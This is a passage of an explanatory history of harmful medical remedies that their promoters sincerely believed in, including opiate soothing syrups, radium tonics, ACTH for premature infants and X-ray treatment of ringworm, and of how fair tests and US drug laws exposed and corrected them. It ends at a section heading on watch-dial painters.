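# How sincerely believed harmful remedies were detected and corrected

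## What is a sincerely believed harmful remedy, and why can it look effective?

A harmful remedy is an intervention meant to help that leaves its recipients worse off on balance than they would have been without it. Medicine has produced many. Parents in the nineteenth century quieted babies with syrups that contained opiates. In the 1920s people drank radium dissolved in water as a tonic. Surgeons performed lobotomies, cutting connections in the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients. Nurseries kept premature babies in air so rich in oxygen that some went blind. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack, but the drugs raised the risk of sudden death.

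Most of the doctors who recommended these treatments believed in them, and so did many patients. Iain Chalmers (2006) writes in *Why fair tests are needed* that health professionals in most if not all fields have inadvertently harmed patients, sometimes on a very wide scale. He adds that patients have also harmed other patients by promoting untested treatments that had seemed to work in their own case.

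A remedy is harmful if people who take it end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. Chemotherapy makes many people ill, but it is not a harmful remedy if it lengthens their lives. Even an inert liquid can be harmful if people take it instead of something that works. For example, the maker of Banbar, an American diabetes product, offered it as an alternative to insulin, which was then the only useful drug for the disease.

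### Sincere error and fraud

A diabetic who gave up insulin for Banbar ran the same risk whether or not the manufacturer believed in it. But under a 1912 law, American officials who wanted to stop a false therapeutic claim had to prove that the promoter intended to defraud buyers. Defendants could escape by showing that they believed in the product, and the rule stood for 26 years. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the government presented evidence in court that Banbar had no effect and disproved the manufacturer's evidence that it did, but still lost because it could not show an intent to defraud.

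Most historical cases mix error with deceit. The magazine American Heritage describes how patent-medicine firms of the 1880s spread distrust of doctors, used suggestion to frighten readers, and publicized testimonials from customers who honestly believed the product had helped them. The seller may be lying while the customer is sincere, and a druggist or doctor who passes the product on may be sincere too. Commercial pressure can also compound an honest mistake. Millions of pregnant women were given diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, over several decades because doctors thought it prevented miscarriage. Chalmers blames both unreliable studies and aggressive marketing, and notes that better studies had already suggested the drug was useless.

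### Detection and correction

Detecting a harmful remedy and correcting it are separate events. Detection happens when someone recognizes evidence of the harm, and correction happens when people abandon or change the practice.

Doctors can keep using a harmful remedy long after evidence against it appears. According to Chalmers, British military surgeons had begun to show the harmful effects of bloodletting by the beginning of the nineteenth century. The Parisian physician Pierre Louis challenged the practice again in 1835. Yet in 1892 William Osler, one of the most influential physicians of the age, wrote in his textbook that in recent decades "we have certainly bled too little". At the start of the twentieth century, orthodox practitioners in Boston who did not bleed patients with pneumonia still risked being judged negligent.

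Even the person who holds the evidence may not act on it. James Lind, the naval surgeon famous for his trial of citrus fruit against scurvy, went on recommending treatments that he himself had found ineffective, some of which contained sulfuric acid, as Doust and Del Mar (2004) recount in *Why do doctors use treatments that do not work?*

How soon a harm is detected depends partly on the kind of injury. A distinctive harm is so unusual that a few cases point to a cause. For example, some daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol developed vaginal cancer, which is very rare in young women. Adverse event reports can be enough to start an inquiry into such a harm. Doctors or patients send these reports to a central body when someone is harmed after using a product, and the body can see several cases together. A common-event harm is an increase in something that also happens often without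 the remedy. Heart patients die suddenly whether or not they take a drug for their heart rhythm, so no single death gives a doctor reason to suspect the drug. Detecting the harm requires comparing death rates among patients who take the drug and those who don't.

### Why experience misleads

When a doctor treats a hundred people and most of them improve, the improvement is real, but it is hard to know what caused it.

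Many illnesses go away by themselves. Testing Treatments' *Why are fair tests of treatments needed?* gives the example of a cold, which lasts about a week with or without treatment. The course of serious diseases also varies without treatment. Doust and Del Mar observe that most drugs work in only 30 or 50 percent of people, and that patients so often get better or worse regardless of treatment that clinical experience is a poor way to judge what works.

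Timing can also make a remedy look effective. People with arthritis tend to seek help during a bad flare-up, which later dies down, so their pain will probably be less at the next visit whatever the doctor prescribes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Most treatments begin when the patient feels worst, so regression to the mean affects most of them.

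A comparison can also mislead because the treated patients differed from the untreated ones from the start, which is called selection bias. Suppose that 80 of every 100 mildly ill patients recover without help, and 40 of every 100 severely ill ones. A doctor who gives an inert drug only to the mild cases will see twice the recovery rate in those who took it, even without intending to skew the comparison. Psychiatrists who used insulin to put people with schizophrenia into comas tended to choose patients with a good outlook, and then credited the comas with the result. Selection bias can also make a useful drug look bad if only the sickest patients receive it.

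Sometimes the benefit is real and the harm appears decades later. In the early twentieth century doctors treated ringworm of the scalp, a fungal infection common in children, with a dose of X-rays that made the hair fall out. A radiologist wrote to the *Times* of London to warn that the rays might injure a child's growing brain, and that the damage might not show until the brain had finished developing. *Another X-Ray Scare* (1909), an unsigned medical editorial, dismissed the idea. It argued that at most 20 percent of the dose reached the surface of the brain, and that a dose that left the skin intact could not damage anything deeper. It also cited some 500 cures a year at one Paris hospital since 1903, 150 to 250 a year at each of two or three London hospitals, and over 1,000 in two years at London's special schools for children with ringworm. These figures may all be correct, but doctors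 had used the method widely for only five or six years, so the thousands of healthy children could not show whether the rays caused an injury that takes longer than that to appear.

X-rays remained the standard treatment until 1960. Palevski, Stiebel-Kalish and Bialer (2026), in *Visual outcomes of sight threatening radiation-induced meningiomas after low-dose head irradiation*, cite estimates that more than 200,000 people were exposed in the 1940s and 1950s alone, and follow-up studies that found a nearly tenfold higher risk of meningioma, a tumor of the brain's lining. The radiologist had predicted a different injury, but the tumors appeared after the kind of delay he feared. Because meningioma is uncommon, the tenfold ratio alone does not show how much harm the average child suffered. Palevski and colleagues attribute the end of the practice to recognition of its long-term risks, whereas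 *Understanding and addressing populations whose prior experience has led to mistrust* dates it to 1960, when an oral antifungal medicine proved effective. If the second account is right, the practice ended more because a convenient substitute became available than because harm was detected.

Finally, failures tend to leave no record. If 100,000 people take a worthless tonic and one in a thousand happens to recover and writes to say so, the maker has 100 honest letters to print. The maker gets no letters from customers who died and few from those who noticed no effect.

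These errors are harder to catch because doctor and patient influence each other. The review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* describes how the two can build a false belief together. A practitioner who has seen many apparent successes expects another, and at the follow-up visit asks questions that invite a favorable answer. The patient, who has spent time and money and likes the practitioner, gives one. This makes the practitioner more confident, which the patient notices and finds reassuring. The underlying habit is confirmation bias, the tendency to gather, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already expects. Agreement between a grateful patient and a satisfied doctor is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. The placebo effect can also make a treatment seem to work, because the setting and manner of care can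 produce a genuine improvement that the treatment's specific action did not. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* lists 26 separate causes of spurious effectiveness in psychotherapy.

### What a fair test adds

Chalmers defines fair tests as those that take steps to reduce the misleading effects of bias and chance. The most basic step is to include a control group of comparable people who do not get the remedy, which shows what would have happened without it. Colds clear up and flare-ups subside in both groups, so any difference between them must come from something other than natural recovery.

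The "comparable" part of that definition is hard to satisfy. If doctors decide who gets the remedy, their choices can introduce selection bias. In a randomized trial, chance decides, so the groups differ only by luck at the start. They will then tend to match even on characteristics that nobody thought to measure, which careful matching by hand cannot achieve. This works only if the staff cannot foresee or undo the assignment. William Silverman (2003), in *Personal reflections on lessons learned from randomized trials involving newborn infants*, recalls that young doctors at his New York hospital repeatedly held the sealed envelopes up to a light to try to read which treatment the next baby would get.

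Blinding means keeping patients, carers or assessors unaware of who received the remedy. It usually requires a sham treatment, such as an inert pill. It is the main protection against confirmation bias and the placebo effect, which an untreated control group does not remove. Doctors did not always welcome it. Silverman and a colleague once asked John Caffey, a pioneer of children's radiology, to read unmarked X-ray films without clinical information, then again a month later, to measure how often such diagnoses were wrong. Caffey refused and told them he would not believe their statistical arguments "even if you proved them to me".

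A trial can do all of this properly and still measure the wrong thing. Some trials measure a surrogate outcome, which is something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. Fluoride increases bone density, which would seem to prevent fractures, but Doust and Del Mar point out that it also increases fractures. If investigators had measured only density, fluoride would have looked effective. Randomized trials also miss harms that appear after investigators stop following the patients.

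A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established practice is no better than doing less, or is worse. Hormone replacement therapy is one of Chalmers's examples. Millions of women took it partly because its promoters claimed that it prevented heart attacks and strokes, but fair tests then found that it raised the risk of both.

### Vitamin E, ACTH and the blind babies

Around 1950, a disease called retrolental fibroplasia was blinding premature infants in richer countries. Blood vessels in the retina swelled and twisted, and in the worst cases scar tissue then detached the retina. The cause was the oxygen in the babies' incubators, but nobody had established this yet. Silverman's 1980 book *Retrolental Fibroplasia* records that researchers proposed more than 50 causes and formally examined about half of them.

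One early suspected cause was a lack of vitamin E. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, the ophthalmologists William and Ella Owens gave the vitamin to alternate infants for ten months. None of the 11 infants who received it developed the disease, compared with 5 of the 15 who didn't receive it. Two senior colleagues were so impressed that they persuaded the Owenses to abandon the comparison and give the vitamin to every baby. Nine other groups then failed to confirm the effect, and the Owenses could not reproduce it convincingly.

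The trial gave a misleading result even though it had a control group. If vitamin E had no effect and 5 of the 26 infants were going to fall ill regardless, all five would be in the untreated group about once in 22 tries. That would be unusual if only one hypothesis were being tested, but with about 25, at least one such chance result was more likely than not. Ending the trial as soon as the figures looked good further increased the risk of a false result. Silverman later described the temptation to do this as "stopping the race when our horse was ahead".

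Silverman's group at Babies Hospital in New York came close to a more dangerous mistake. In February 1950 Frederick Blodi, an ophthalmologist there, saw early signs of the disease in an eight-week-old girl. Her father was a biochemistry professor at Columbia University, and her mother had had six miscarriages before her. By Silverman's account, the doctors panicked. Blodi suggested ACTH, a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands, which they thought might curb the growth of blood vessels. No one had given it to a newborn before, so they guessed the dose from animal experiments. The vessels improved, but the girl became ravenously hungry and stopped growing. Frightened by these side effects, the doctors cut the dose, and her eyes got worse. When they raised it again, her eyes improved, and she went home with nearly normal sight.

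The experience would have been very convincing to those present, since the disease had seemed to change as the dose went up and down. But Silverman had a reason for doubt from the beginning. His 1977 article *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* reprints the note he wrote in the girl's chart the day after the diagnosis, which mentions at least one baby whose early changes had gone away without treatment. He thought it very unlikely that the girl's would do the same, but warned that the possibility would make any apparent benefit uncertain.

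The team then treated 31 infants with early signs of the disease with ACTH, and 25 left the hospital with normal eyes. At Lincoln Hospital, also in New York, seven infants with early disease had not received ACTH, because its value was unproved, and six of them went blind. Silverman writes that he and his colleague Richard Day "felt sure ACTH prevented blindness". But they hesitated because the seventh Lincoln infant and another baby, whom Blodi had followed, had recovered untreated, and because they knew that rates of the disease varied widely between hospitals. They asked their chairman for permission to run a randomized trial at both hospitals, and he told them they must do it.

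Staff drew marbles of two colors from a jar to decide who got the drug. Silverman saw the head nurse shake the jar, look away and draw a marble as instructed. The nurse disliked the result, so she put the marble back and kept drawing until she got the color she wanted.

| Group | Infants | Blind in one or both eyes |
|---|---|---|
| First series, Babies Hospital, ACTH | 31 | 4 |
| Lincoln Hospital, no ACTH | 7 | 6 |
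| Randomized trial, ACTH | 15 | about a third |
| Randomized trial, no ACTH | 18 | about a fifth |

There were also more deaths and fatal infections among the treated infants in the trial. Two years later William Owens reported that about three quarters of infants with the early changes returned to normal without treatment.

That figure accounts for almost all the recoveries in the first series. Three quarters of 31 infants is about 23, so about 23 would be expected to recover without the drug, and the doctors saw 25 recover. If each infant had a three-in-four chance of recovering unaided, 25 or more would recover in about 31 percent of such series, so chance could explain the small difference.

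The Lincoln infants' outcomes are harder to explain by chance. With the same three-in-four chance of recovery, the probability that at least six of seven go blind is 7 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75 + 0.25⁷, or about 0.0013, roughly one in 750. The doctors noticed this group after the fact, which makes the cluster less surprising than if they had chosen the group beforehand, but chance alone is still a poor explanation. It is more likely that the infants at the two hospitals differed, perhaps in how sick they were, how far the disease had advanced when it was found, or how the nurseries cared for them. This is selection bias. Adding more babies to each side of the comparison would not have removed it, but drawing lots within each hospital did.

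The trial was too small to show that ACTH caused blindness. If the "third" of treated infants who went blind means five of 15, and the "fifth" of untreated infants means four of 18, chance alone would produce a gap at least that unfavorable to the drug in more than a third of such trials. The result for the untreated infants is more informative, because about 15 of the 18 would have gone blind if the Lincoln experience had been typical, and only about four did. There was no sign of a benefit to weigh against the extra deaths, so there was no longer a case for giving the hormone.

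Small trials can also miss real harms. The notes to Silverman's book describe a 1954 trial of two oxygen levels at Bellevue Hospital in New York, in which 9 of 45 infants (20 percent) died in one group and 12 of 40 (30 percent) died in the other. Even if the oxygen level had no effect on deaths, a difference that large would appear by chance in about one of every five repetitions. Day and his collaborators calculated in 1979 that a trial this small had only a one in eight chance of detecting a true 50 percent rise in the death rate. An 80 percent chance would have required 313 infants in each group.

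## How were opiate soothing syrups and other patent medicines exposed?

Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup was a mixture of morphine, alcohol and syrup that American parents gave to teething babies through much of the nineteenth century. It was a patent medicine, which usually meant a remedy that was trademarked but not patented and sold without a prescription. Makers did not have to disclose the ingredients, and most parents did not know that the syrup contained an opiate.

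*Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* (Bause, 2012) recounts a story told in Bangor, Maine, that Charlotte Winslow created the recipe in 1807 for her own teething twins. If the story is true, the remedy began in good faith. A younger daughter married a druggist whose firm, Curtis & Perkins, later sold the syrup across North America and the British Commonwealth. In Pharmacy Times, the pharmacist Karen Berger cites an 1868 court summary that put sales at more than 1.5 million bottles a year.

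Bause gives the syrup's original strength as 65 mg of morphine per fluid ounce, or about 8 mg per teaspoonful, which was then an eighth of an ounce. The directions were to give a baby of six months or older one teaspoonful three or four times a day. The San Francisco doctor W. F. M’Nutt, in *Mrs. Winslow’s Soothing Syrup—a Poison* (1872), estimated that one teaspoonful equaled 20 drops of laudanum, which is opium dissolved in alcohol. He wrote that no physician would dare give a child of that age more than three drops. Doctors did give opium to infants, so they objected mainly to the size of the dose and the secrecy.

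### What parents saw

The makers advertised the syrup as "perfectly harmless" and promised that after a natural sleep "the little cherub awakes as bright as a button" (quoted in Morris, *Opium*). Parents could confirm part of this themselves, because morphine dulls pain and brings on sleep. The FDA historian John Swann writes in *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory* that the few patent medicines that probably worked were the opiate syrups for quieting infants. In *The Great American Fraud* (1905), the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams recalls a New York lawyer who asked his office cleaner how she could go to a ball with two young children at home. She told him they were all right: "just wan teaspoonful of Winslow's an' they lay like the dead till mornin'."

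An overdose looked like the kind of illness that parents bought the syrup to treat. M'Nutt describes a mother whose five-month-old was restless and constipated. A neighbor recommended a teaspoonful of the syrup to regulate the bowels, and the mother gave two that day. The child slept heavily and refused the breast, but she did not suspect the syrup, so she gave three more teaspoonfuls the next day and another the following morning. She brought the child, now sleeping constantly, to M'Nutt that day. When he saw the tightly contracted pupils and asked about opium, she replied that the child had taken nothing but soothing syrup.

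That child swallowed more than half a grain (32 mg) of morphine in 46 hours. It recovered after M'Nutt ordered brandy and coffee and told the mother to keep it awake. He thought the child had survived only because earlier, smaller doses had made it tolerant. His partner had seen a five-week-old die within hours of a single half teaspoonful. Tolerance made honest advice dangerous. A mother who had started her baby on a few drops could truthfully tell a neighbor that a full teaspoonful did no harm, and the neighbor's baby might die of it.

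Withdrawal also misled parents. A Detroit physician told Adams about a railroad man in Kansas City whose small daughter took a patent medicine for diarrhea. The diarrhea stopped, but it returned each time the family stopped the medicine. Diarrhea is also a symptom of opiate withdrawal, so each return looked to the parents like proof that she still needed the medicine. They learned only years later that she was addicted. The doctors who gave ACTH to a premature baby at Babies Hospital had drawn a similar conclusion when her eyes worsened on a lower dose.

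### Warnings in the medical journals

Opium poisoning had distinctive signs in a living child. The pupils shrank to pinpoints, breathing slowed, and nobody could properly wake the child. Doctors who examined these children therefore recognized the danger early, without a control group. *Poisoning by Winslow's Soothing Syrup* records that in 1868 the editors of the Medical and Surgical Reporter responded to one case by calling for a legal ban on the syrup.

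Chemical evidence came the next year. An army doctor named Murray found a six-month-old apparently dying after two teaspoonfuls of syrup in ten hours, and had a chemist analyze what was left in the bottle. *Teething Syrups and Powders* (1870) reports that about ten drachms yielded 1.14 grains of morphine and other opium alkaloids, or about 59 mg per ounce, which is close to Bause's figure. Murray wanted the analysis published to warn the medical profession and, through it, the public.

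Few parents read medical journals, however, and the reports went on for decades. In 1884, A. B. Hirsh told the Philadelphia County Medical Society, in *Notes on a Case of Poisoning from Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*, about a 20-month-old boy whose mother had followed the directions. She gave him four half-teaspoonful doses in about 14 hours and insisted that half of each had spilled. By morning the boy sat in his high chair with his head hanging and recognized nobody. Hirsh believed the boy would have died without treatment. Two colleagues mentioned similar cases of their own. Hirsh urged doctors to report such cases, hoping that "continuous agitation" would eventually lead the public to demand regulation.

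Doctors outside the United States also raised the alarm. In 1891 the surgeon William Taylor told the upper house of Queensland's parliament that medical men were constantly finding infants in comas with contracted pupils, and that it was very hard to get mothers or nurses to admit they had given a soothing medicine. John Oxley Library's *The Baby Killer* (2016) quotes the speech and describes the 1896 inquest on an infant, Harry Fietell, whose mother had regularly used the syrup to make the child sleep. The post-mortem confirmed narcotic poisoning.

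Manufacturers answered such critics with a charge that Adams summarizes as "You attack us because we cure your patients". The charge was plausible because doctors lost fees when parents treated babies at home. Many medical journals also carried advertisements for secret remedies that the makers promoted to physicians.

### How many infants died

Nobody counted the deaths. Writers often put them in the thousands, and M'Nutt's article shows how one such estimate arose. Murray had found that San Francisco druggists sold about 100,000 two-ounce bottles a year. M'Nutt guessed that the whole country used 75 times as much, or 15 million ounces. He then argued that any reasonable person would grant that so much morphine, in the hands of people ignorant of its effects, "must send its thousands" to the grave. His 15 million ounces would fill 7.5 million two-ounce bottles, five times the sales in the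 court summary of 1868.

The deaths that doctors reported are certainly an undercount. Lillian Climo notes in an article for the International Museum of Surgical Science that infants often died in this period and people seldom blamed the syrup. A fretful baby who took medicine, slept and died could easily seem to have died of illness. *Death in Soothing Syrup* (1890) describes how a Quebec coroner named Belleau investigated one such death and found that the syrup was nearly 40 percent liquid extract of opium. He made further inquiries and learned that five other families had each lost a child in the same way. The report does not name the brand. Given the doses and sales, it is believable that these products killed thousands of children over the years they were sold, but nobody has evidence for a particular number.

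### Adams and the newspapers

Newspapers could have carried the doctors' warnings to parents, but patent-medicine firms were the largest advertisers in the country. Adams showed that F. J. Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure, printed a clause in red on his advertising contracts that voided them if the state passed a hostile law. When an Illinois legislator introduced such a bill, Cheney wrote to about forty papers to remind them of the clause. By his own account, all of them ran an article against the legislator the following week. Cheney recommended the method to his trade association, and many large firms adopted it.

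Adams's series ran in ten parts in Collier's, a national magazine, from October 7, 1905, until the next February. Much of its evidence was already in print or on file. For headache powders based on acetanilide, a painkiller that could stop the heart, he searched newspaper reports from 1903 to 1905 and listed 23 people who had died after taking one without a prescription. Local papers had usually left out the brand. Each report had covered an isolated case, and Adams brought them together, much as a central body now does with adverse event reports. He also found that New York City's health department had gone more than two years without publishing analyses that showed dangerous amounts of cocaine in catarrh powders.

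Adams added little to what M'Nutt and Hirsh had known about soothing syrups, and some of his material was weak. In one letter, a druggist described a mother who gave syrup to two children, became alarmed, and raised three more without it. The first two grew up to drink and take drugs, and the other three were healthy. A comparison of five siblings proves very little, and M'Nutt had speculated just as freely that giving infants opium led to drunkenness in adulthood. But Adams reached readers who would never have opened a medical journal, and they learned that a familiar brand contained morphine.

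Knowing this did not always change what people bought. The same druggist, in San José, California, had a customer whose baby was using up a bottle of Winslow's every third day. He sent her word that the syrup was harmful, "but without effect". In Chicago, a cut-rate drugstore put up a sign calling patent medicines worthless and had its salesmen repeat this at the counter. Patent medicines still made up a third of its business, compared with about two thirds at an average small store. The difference may reflect the warnings or the kind of customer who shopped there.

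### The 1906 Act

Reformers had introduced about a hundred bills for a national food and drug law since 1879. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture from 1883, kept the effort going. Swann (2006), in *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection*, credits him with uniting women's clubs, state officials, pharmacists and doctors behind the cause. But Wiley cared more about food than drugs. In his best-known experiment, begun in 1902, he fed measured amounts of borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives to young volunteers whom the press named the Poison Squad. The final push for the law, which would also protect babies from opiate syrups, came from Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle*, which disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on June 30, 1906, the same day as a meat inspection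 law.

The Act covered food and drugs that crossed state lines. Drug makers had to state on the label the amount of any of 11 dangerous ingredients, including morphine, opium, heroin, cocaine and alcohol. Drugs had to meet official standards of strength and purity or carry a label explaining how they differed. No label could be "false or misleading in any particular".

A firm could still sell morphine for babies if it printed the amount on the label, which did not have to list other ingredients. The firm did not have to show that a product was safe or that it worked, and the government could not keep a new drug off the market. Courts could impose a fine of up to $200 for a first offense and a year in jail, but fines were often little more than $50, and a chief chemist complained that some firms treated them as a license fee.

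Dr. Winchell's Teething Syrup, which also contained morphine, illustrates the gap. In 1910 the government had it declared misbranded because, according to Bause, its makers falsely claimed it cured diarrhea, dysentery and diphtheria.

### How the morphine came out

Mrs. Winslow's syrup contained 26 mg of morphine per ounce by 1911 and none by 1915. Berger adds that regulators forced the makers to drop the word "soothing" from the name. In the United States, the opiate was removed at least 15 years before druggists stopped selling the product in the 1930s. It is less clear whether the syrup sold in Queensland still contained morphine, because American law did not apply there. A 1915 advertisement in a Queensland newspaper still recommended a teaspoonful three or four times a day from the age of six months, the same dose that had alarmed M'Nutt.

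Several pressures acted at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The labeling rule took effect after 1906, and New York's pharmacy board had recently ordered a poison label for the syrup. In 1911 the American Medical Association (AMA) published *Nostrums and Quackery*, a book for the public. Its chapter "Baby Killers" described four more deaths from normal doses of Winslow's, according to Morris. The National Library of Medicine recounts that newspapers and magazines joined the AMA's campaign, retail druggists pledged to stop selling the syrups over the counter, and the Harrison Act of 1914, a federal narcotics law, finally made the trade illegal.

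Labeling probably contributed to the first reduction. The strength was near 60 mg in 1869, after at least a year of published warnings, and less than half that five years after makers had to start printing it on the label. A firm that must print the amount has a reason to lower it, particularly if competitors can advertise that they use none. In an advertisement held by the Wellcome Collection, the British maker Alfred Fennings promised that his powders for babies contained no "calomel, opium, morphia". But Bause does not say when in those four decades the reduction happened, and no one seems to have measured how the labels alone affected sales.

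The reduction also left a dangerous product. On M'Nutt's scale, a teaspoonful of the 1911 syrup equaled about eight drops of laudanum, still more than twice his limit for a six-month-old. The manufacturer removed the remaining morphine only around the time of a law that restricted the drug itself. Publicity mattered mostly because it created support for these laws. Publicity alone was not always enough, since even a personal warning had not dissuaded the mother in San José. The doctors' case reports and Murray's analysis supplied the facts for everyone who came later, yet 47 years passed between the editors' call for a ban and a morphine-free syrup.

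### Sincere belief as a legal defense

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 Act's ban on misleading labels did not cover false promises of a cure, even deliberate ones. The ban had seemed to cover them, and officials had enforced it that way until a Missouri seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" objected. His labels included the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", and prosecutors alleged that he knew the treatment did not work. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress had meant to ban only false statements about what a product was, possibly including its strength and purity.

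Holmes's reasoning partly concerned honest sellers, since the Act punished misbranding whether or not the seller intended fraud. He thought it natural for sellers to risk punishment for honest mistakes about the identity of their goods, but he doubted that Congress had meant to make them "answerable for mistaken praise" or to set official standards "in regions where opinions are far apart". The defense had similarly argued that schools of medicine disagreed so radically about drugs that a claim of cure was an opinion about the future. This concern was reasonable in 1911, when orthodox doctors also held many mistaken beliefs about treatment. But the government answered that cure-all claims were demonstrably false and were the trade's main abuse. Three justices dissented.

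President William Howard Taft protested that the ruling cast doubt on more than 150 pending cases. Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" statements about curative effects. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916). Prosecutors could now pursue a seller who lied about a cure, but one who "personally believed in his fake remedy" went free, as Wallace Janssen (1981) writes in *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels*.

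Adams had already come across such believers in the company behind Orangeine, a headache powder that contained acetanilide. The company's president was a respected Yale graduate, and one of its largest stockholders was the actor William Gillette. Adams understood that both men took the powder constantly and were "genuine believers in it". Under the 1912 rule, the defense could have used their habit as evidence.

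Because the rule protected sincere sellers of deadly remedies, it also discouraged officials from acting on the strongest medical evidence. Banbar, sold as a substitute for insulin, was an extract of horsetail weed marketed by a shirt salesman. The government lost its case against Banbar even though, as Swann writes, it had established in court that diabetics were dying while they used the product. The amendment was still of some use. Seizures of misbranded and adulterated drugs rose in the 1920s and 1930s, according to the FDA's *Part I: The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Other agencies had some power over advertising and the mails, and the Federal Trade Commission used its power against Radithor, a radium drink.

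### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1933 the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, persuaded the new Roosevelt administration to seek a stronger law. Industry and advertisers defeated the first bill. The agency then took an exhibit of dangerous but legal products on tour, and a reporter named it the Chamber of Horrors. It included Banbar and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman. Organized women's clubs again supplied most of the public support, but after four years no bill had passed.

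In October 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new infection drug that patients had previously taken as large tablets. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It had not tested the mixture for safety or looked up the solvent in the medical literature, and Swann notes that either step would have revealed the danger. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA staff searched warehouses, pharmacies, doctors' offices and home medicine cabinets for the remaining bottles.

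Massengill had broken the law only by calling its product an elixir, since an elixir had to contain alcohol and this one had none. The government charged the company with misbranding, but selling the poison under another name would have been legal.

Franklin Roosevelt signed the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* on June 25, 1938, eight months after the elixir went on sale. The deaths had come quickly, from one product with one known maker, and the solvent's effects could not be mistaken for restful sleep, as an opiate syrup's could. They helped bring about the law, which decades of case reports about syrups had not done, although the bill was also the product of five years' drafting and lobbying. Manufacturers now had to provide scientific evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the government could stop a false claim without proving fraud, so a maker's sincerity no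 longer mattered on either point. The Act did not require evidence that a drug worked, but Congress added that requirement in 1962.

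## What ended the trade in radium tonics?

Radium is a radioactive metal that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898. Within fifteen years American doctors were giving it to patients by mouth and by injection, and in the 1920s anyone could buy drinking water with radium dissolved in it. The trade faded in the early 1930s. Much of the evidence against it came from young factory workers who had swallowed radium, though not as a remedy.

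### Why doctors trusted small doses

Doctors already used radium's rays to destroy tumors from outside the body, and scientists had found that the water at several famous hot springs was radioactive. Gray writes in *For that Healthy Glow, Drink Radiation!* that nobody knew what made the springs healthful, so radioactivity was as good a guess as any. The water's radioactivity came from radon, a gas that radium gives off as it decays and that doctors then called emanation. Radon loses half its strength every 3.8 days, so bottled spring water was nearly inert by the time a customer opened it. Firms therefore sold emanators, devices that added fresh radon to water at home.

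Other firms sold radium itself. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, a large producer, ran a medical laboratory and a journal called *Radium*. The laboratory's director, Frederick Proescher, injected 34 people with radium and reported in 1913 and 1914 that patients tolerated doses well up to 1,000 microcuries, the radioactivity of one milligram of radium. Rowland (1994), a former head of the radium research center at Argonne National Laboratory, considers this a serious investigation. But Proescher published too soon to see an injury that took years to appear, and the 16 patients he described in detail had arthritis, which flares up and subsides on its own.

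The AMA approved the company's radium solutions in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932, according to *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022). Popular Science's *The radioactive 'miracle water' that killed its believers* draws on the work of the historian Maria Rentetzi, who argues that radium became mainstream medicine because the radium industry wanted it to.

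The AMA tried to protect patients from worthless products. In August 1916 its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry announced that it would refuse any emanator that produced less than 2 microcuries of radon a day, because experts thought smaller amounts had no value. ORAU's museum page *The Radio-Rem Emanator (ca. 1920)* reprints the decision. The rule caught sellers who cheated on the dose, but the Council assumed that the full dose was good for people. As late as April 1931 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made two sellers stop claiming that their devices made water radioactive, even though customers were safer with these devices than with ones that worked.

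### Radithor

William J. A. Bailey, who had dropped out of Harvard and called himself a doctor, began selling Radithor from East Orange, New Jersey, in 1925. Each half-ounce bottle cost a dollar and contained distilled water with at least one microcurie each of radium-226, the ordinary form, and radium-228, a shorter-lived form known as mesothorium. Bailey guaranteed that Radithor was "harmless in every respect" and offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle contained less radium than stated. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* notes that no one ever did.

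His booklet listed more than 150 conditions that Radithor might relieve, including heart disease, leukemia, impotence and wrinkles. He sold more than 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930.

### What radium does in bone

Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, and the body handles it in much the same way. About a fifth of the radium a person swallows enters the blood, and the body then excretes most of that too. Researchers measured patients who had been injected with radium at a state hospital in Elgin, Illinois, and found that the fraction left after *t* days was about 0.54 × *t*^−0.52. This is 9 percent after a month, 2.5 percent after a year and 0.5 percent after twenty years. The remainder is mostly in the skeleton. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years, so it irradiates the bone for the rest of the person's life.

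Radium and its decay products emit alpha particles, which cause most of the damage. Bailey told customers that the alpha ray "is not penetrating and is not destructive". He was right that it is not penetrating, and alpha particles that strike the skin from outside do little harm. Inside bone they travel only 40 to 80 thousandths of a millimeter, so the cells next to the radium absorb all of their energy (Loutit, 1970, *Malignancy from Radium*). Bone cells die, and in the jaw, infection from the gums can then spread into the dead bone. Damage to the marrow causes anemia. Cancers of the bone or of the lining of the skull's air spaces may appear five to more than fifty years after exposure.

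A person could therefore drink radium for a year or two, feel well and recommend it to friends. Many customers would have gone on feeling well. Rowland reports that the great majority of people who took radium into their bodies had no recognizable injury, and that the risk of bone cancer in women appears very low if less than 100 microcuries of radium-226 reaches the blood. If radium-226 and radium-228 count equally, a customer would have needed about 250 bottles to absorb 100 microcuries (250 × 2 × 0.2). Bailey sold enough for at most about 1,600 people to reach that level. These figures are rough because radium-228 may be more harmful, and Loutit doubted that researchers had ruled out some risk at lower doses. Still, thousands of satisfied customers were probably telling the truth about a product that was deadly to its heaviest users.

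### The watch-dial painters

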